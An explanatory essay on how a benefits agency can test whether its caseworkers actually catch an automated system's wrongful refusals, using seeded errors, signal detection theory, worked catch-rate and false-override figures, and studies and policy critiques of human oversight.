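If the benefits agency relies on caseworkers to catch its system's mistakes, they are part of the safety design and need testing like any other part. The agency has to measure what share of the mistakes its own caseworkers catch. It can't use a figure from published experiments, because the share depends on the files, the screen, the time people have and the kind of error.

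### Microsoft's goal A5

Microsoft's 2022 Standard requires this kind of test. Under goal A5, a product team names the people who will oversee a system and lists what they need in order to interpret it, override it and stay aware of automation bias. The team then chooses how to evaluate whether those people can carry out each oversight function "in realistic conditions of system use". It sets release criteria, evaluates a near-release version and records the results. Where Microsoft isn't responsible for the oversight, it gives guidance to the organisation that is. A supplier with the same rule would leave the test to the agency, which makes sense because the agency employs the caseworkers.

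Two things weaken the goal. A team that misses its criteria must consult reviewers and plan how to manage the gap until it can close it, but A5 doesn't require the team to delay the release. The Standard also marks many evaluations for repetition after release, but not the A5 test. Caseworkers will probably be most alert in their first weeks with a system, so a single test before release would measure them at their best.

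### Designing the test

Gaube and colleagues describe three ways oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. People can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. The agency needs a different test for each.

A test of joint performance compares three results on the same set of claims: the system alone, caseworkers who can't see its recommendation, and caseworkers who can. Claims are assigned at random, and no caseworker sees the same claim twice. Results should be reported separately for claims the system got right and claims it got wrong, because an average can hide a loss in accuracy on one of them. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided groups judging detailed plans for AI agents recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans. With AI help, groups recognised 81.2% or 84.9% of them, depending on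 the kind of help, but were better at recognising safe plans.

The agency tests error detection with seeded errors, which are known mistakes that testers place among real cases. The best ones to use are mistakes the system has made, such as refusals that claimants overturned on appeal. People with irregular earnings, such as couriers, receive three quarters of the agency's wrongful refusals, so about three quarters of the seeded errors should involve irregular earnings. If testers choose only glaring mistakes, the catch rate will be misleadingly high. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately falsified some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four.

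The agency should count the decisions caseworkers make as well as the doubts they express. Experts in the *EduPanel* test caught 44% of the errors overall and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. But they changed their own rating in only 21% of cases where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% where it was right. For each file, testers should record whether the caseworker reversed the refusal, whether that decision was correct, and how long it took. They should report false overrides, where a caseworker reverses a correct refusal, as well as caught errors.

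To test whether people can take over, the agency has to rehearse. On an ordinary working day, someone triggers an alert without warning the managers on duty and times how long they take to stop the letters. Caseworkers then decide claims by hand. The agency receives about 400 claims a day, so if each takes an hour, it needs 53 caseworkers to keep up. If it has ten, they can decide 75 claims a day, and the queue grows by 325 a day. A rehearsal at one office can reveal this shortage before a real failure.

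### A worked example

Suppose the agency gives its caseworkers 500 refusals to review, 100 of which are seeded errors. They catch 45 of the errors, a catch rate of 45%, and wrongly reverse 20 of the 400 correct refusals, a false override rate of 5%.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse this kind of task with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to raise the alarm. In the theory, each file gives the caseworker some amount of evidence that the refusal is wrong. Wrong refusals give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. She reverses the refusal when the evidence passes her own threshold. If *H* is the catch rate and *F* the false override rate, then

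sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Here *z*(0.45) is −0.13 and *z*(0.05) is −1.64, so *d*′ is about 1.5 and *c* is about 0.9.

A *d*′ of zero would mean that caseworkers couldn't tell wrong refusals from right ones. A positive *c* means that they lean towards leaving refusals alone. If they had the same *d*′ but no such leaning, they would catch about 78% of the errors and also reverse 22% of the correct refusals. Better evidence or training may raise *d*′, while instructions and incentives mostly change *c*. For example, if caseworkers must write a report every time they override the system, dropping that rule would probably lower *c* without raising *d*′. The values of *d*′ and *c* are approximate because the theory assumes two bell curves of equal width.

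The 45% is uncertain too. Its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.10

so the true catch rate could reasonably be anywhere from 35% to 55%, and the range would be wider if many of the errors came from one fault. The results say very little about individuals. If each of ten caseworkers saw ten seeded errors and all were equally good, their scores could easily range from two to seven.

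Testers must also check that the 400 "correct" refusals are correct. If they drew them at random from past decisions without checking, about eight would be wrong, and the test would count a caseworker who spotted one as having made a false override.

The next table applies the same rates to a year's refusals.

| | In the test | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 200 |
| Caught | 45 | 90 |
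| Correct refusals | 400 | 9,800 |
| Wrongly reversed | 20 | 490 |
| Right without review | 80% | 98% |
| Right after review | 85% | 94% |

The caseworkers perform identically in the test and in service, but they improve accuracy in the test and reduce it in service because correct refusals are much more common in service. The review may still do more good than harm, but only if a wrongful refusal is at least five and a half times as bad as a wrong payment.

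### Why frequent seeding flatters people

Caseworkers probably wouldn't keep up a 45% catch rate in service. In the test, one refusal in five is wrong, while in their daily work it is one in 50, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Signal detection theory gives one reason. If *p* is the share of refusals that are wrong, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes in total is

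*c* = ln[(1 − *p*) / *p*] / *d*′

With *d*′ at 1.5, this is about 0.9 when 20% of refusals are wrong, which matches the caseworkers in the example. When 2% are wrong, it is about 2.6. The table shows how the outcomes of a year's refusals would change if caseworkers became that cautious, or moved only part of the way from 0.9 to 2.6.

| Threshold (*c*) | Errors caught, of 200 | Correct refusals wrongly reversed, of 9,800 |
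|---|---|---|
| 0.9, as in the test | 90 | 490 |
| 1.5 | 46 | 117 |
| 2.6 | 7 | 4 |

At the last threshold, the agency would be paying for a review that corrects seven errors a year. Few people would adjust so completely, and an agency that cares more about wrongful refusals than wrong payments wouldn't want them to. If it considers a wrongful refusal ten times as bad, the best threshold is about 1.0. But caseworkers can gradually become more cautious without anyone deciding that they should.

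The agency can avoid most of this by seeding errors rarely. One seeded error in every 100 files would raise the total error rate only from 2% to about 3%. But the agency would then need a year to collect 100 results. After three months it would have about 25, with a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points, so it could detect a collapse but not a slow decline.

### Where a check breaks down

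A catch rate doesn't explain why people miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed 36 people as they oversaw an AI agent that wrote short Python programs. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the compulsory automatic checks. The researchers had told everyone that those checks covered only basic functions.

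One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would miss it. The researchers traced how far people got in the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
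| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed another two defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28, or 39%. The most common failure was to make only irrelevant checks. Many participants reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work, which looks like oversight in an activity log. In five tasks, people had the evidence on their screen but misread it.

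Participants' confidence was not a reliable sign that they had found the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded, compared with 5.8 minutes on the others, though they may have spent some of the longer time fixing the defect.

A benefits agency could trace how caseworkers handle its seeded errors in the same way. If caseworkers never open the original payslip, the agency might put it on the first screen. If they open it and misread a courier's income, they need training or a colleague who knows that kind of work. If they recognise the mistake and approve the refusal anyway, the cause is more likely to be a target or a nervous manager.

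The study also supports keeping the timing of tests secret. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how they had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One participant reported starting to suspect a trap. Practice may explain part of the rise, but caseworkers who know when they are being tested will probably check more carefully too.

The effect of a recent failure may fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the code had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive. If it holds more widely, it is another reason to distrust tests in which every fifth file is wrong. The tasks were short and the defects varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from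 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the 39% is not a reliable guide to benefits claims.

### What an override rate can't show

Many organisations record how often staff override a system, because the software collects the figure automatically. Regulators have encouraged them to pay attention to this figure. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says in its guidance that reviewers shouldn't "routinely" apply an automated recommendation.

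Neither a low nor a high override rate shows by itself whether oversight works. A perfect caseworker would override only the 2% of the agency's refusals that are wrong. A caseworker who overrode 200 refusals a year at random would have the same rate, but she would correct about four errors and reverse about 196 correct decisions. The caseworkers in the worked example would override 580 refusals a year, or 5.8%, but fewer than one in six of those overrides would be right.

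An agency that fears looking too automated might ask staff to override the system more often. Staff would then override on weaker evidence without getting better at spotting the system's errors. The override rate is useful only when the agency also knows how many overrides were correct and how many errors staff missed. To find out, it needs to plant known errors among the cases staff review or get independent decisions on a sample of cases.

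### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that governments should demand evidence that human oversight works before relying on it. He examined 41 policy documents, some of which restrict decisions made solely by machines, some of which stress that officials keep their discretion, and some of which require "meaningful" human input. He argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although most research suggests that people can't do so reliably. American judges, for instance, often override risk scores, but typically to detain people whose scores favored release.

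Green's second argument is that ineffective oversight can do worse than fail to protect people, because it makes a faulty system acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they exercised their own discretion and the score didn't determine the sentence. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them, so there is no reason to use one that mustn't change any. He thinks the Court should have asked whether the score was good enough to use in sentencing at all.

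Oversight can also shift blame onto the people expected to catch a system's errors. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigators. The investigators could have been more careful, but they hadn't chosen to use the system.

Green therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it. They should first rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the system is, then ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the deciding. In cases between these, people should decide, using the algorithm only where research shows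 that it improves their decisions. At the benefits agency, comparing income with a limit takes little discretion, but judging whether somebody had a good reason to miss an appointment takes a lot.

When people will work with an algorithm, Green proposes testing the two together in experiments before the agency adopts it. The first experiments would involve members of the public, because these are quick and cheap, and later ones would involve the officials who will use the algorithm. The agency would publish the evidence, and an elected body or a public consultation would have to approve the plan. None of the policies he reviewed required testing people and the algorithm together before use.

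EU regulators have since moved partly towards his view. In a paper on automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a person doesn't in itself ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability (EDPS, 2025).

The evidence is less one-sided than Green's conclusion. Green himself notes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, and Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed. But mixed results still support his main demand, because an agency can't assume that its own oversight works when oversight has failed elsewhere.

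A seeded-error test also addresses only part of his criticism. A caseworker who applied the agency's rule on missed appointments to a claimant in hospital would get full marks, so someone has to check separately whether the rule is acceptable.

### Cost, ethics and the value of a person

The test would take roughly half a year of one person's work: 92 hours to review 500 files at 11 minutes each, about 400 hours to confirm that 400 refusals are correct, and another 500 hours for other caseworkers to decide the 500 claims without the recommendation. The review the agency wants to test would occupy one caseworker full time every year, so the effort seems proportionate. A small council might not manage the test alone, but several councils that use the same system could share the files and still test their own staff.

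A more serious objection is that seeding errors in real cases could put a family's payment at risk, which would be indefensible as a way to find out whether a caseworker is paying attention. Testers can avoid this by changing the names on copies of closed claims and placing them in the ordinary queue, with software that blocks any letter or payment. Airports similarly add images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. Seeding errors also involves deceiving staff. The agency can tell everyone that tests happen without saying when, and promise not to discipline anyone over the results. Ten seeded errors per caseworker would be too few to judge individuals reliably anyway.

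Some people would keep a human reviewer even if accuracy didn't improve. Green partly agrees, citing Reuben Binns for the view that treating people as individuals requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context. A claimant may want someone to listen to her and explain the refusal, and a caseworker can notice when a rule produces an absurd result. A reviewer who signs refusals without reading them provides neither benefit. These benefits are good reasons to employ a person, but they require a different test. The agency would check whether claimants can reach the caseworker, whether she gives real reasons, and whether she can depart from the rule. It shouldn't also count her as a safeguard against misread payslips.

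### After a failed test

The agency's limit is one wrongful refusal in 1,000, or about ten a year. To meet it, caseworkers would have to catch 95% of the 200 errors. The caseworkers in the example caught 45%, which is far too few, so the agency has three options.

The agency can redesign the review. If caseworkers who didn't see the recommendation got 65 of the 100 seeded claims right, showing it may be preventing 20 corrections, and the agency could hide it until caseworkers have decided. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, so more training shouldn't be the automatic response. The agency then needs to test the new design with different errors. Even a good redesign is unlikely to raise the correction rate from 45% to 95%.

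It can narrow the use by withdrawing the system from claims with irregular earnings, which would remove 150 of the 200 errors. Caseworkers would then have to catch about 80% of the remaining 50 to meet the limit. At their present rate, 27 or 28 errors would stand, or about one in 350 refusals, which is much better than before but still over the limit.

Alternatively, the agency can stop automating refusals. The system could recommend only payments, and caseworkers would decide the other 10,000 claims from the file, without a recommendation. This would take five or more extra caseworkers, which may cancel the saving that justified the system. Unaided caseworkers also make mistakes. If they wrongly refused more than 110 eligible claimants, they would make more wrongful refusals than the review that failed, so the agency should check its results for unaided caseworkers before it chooses.
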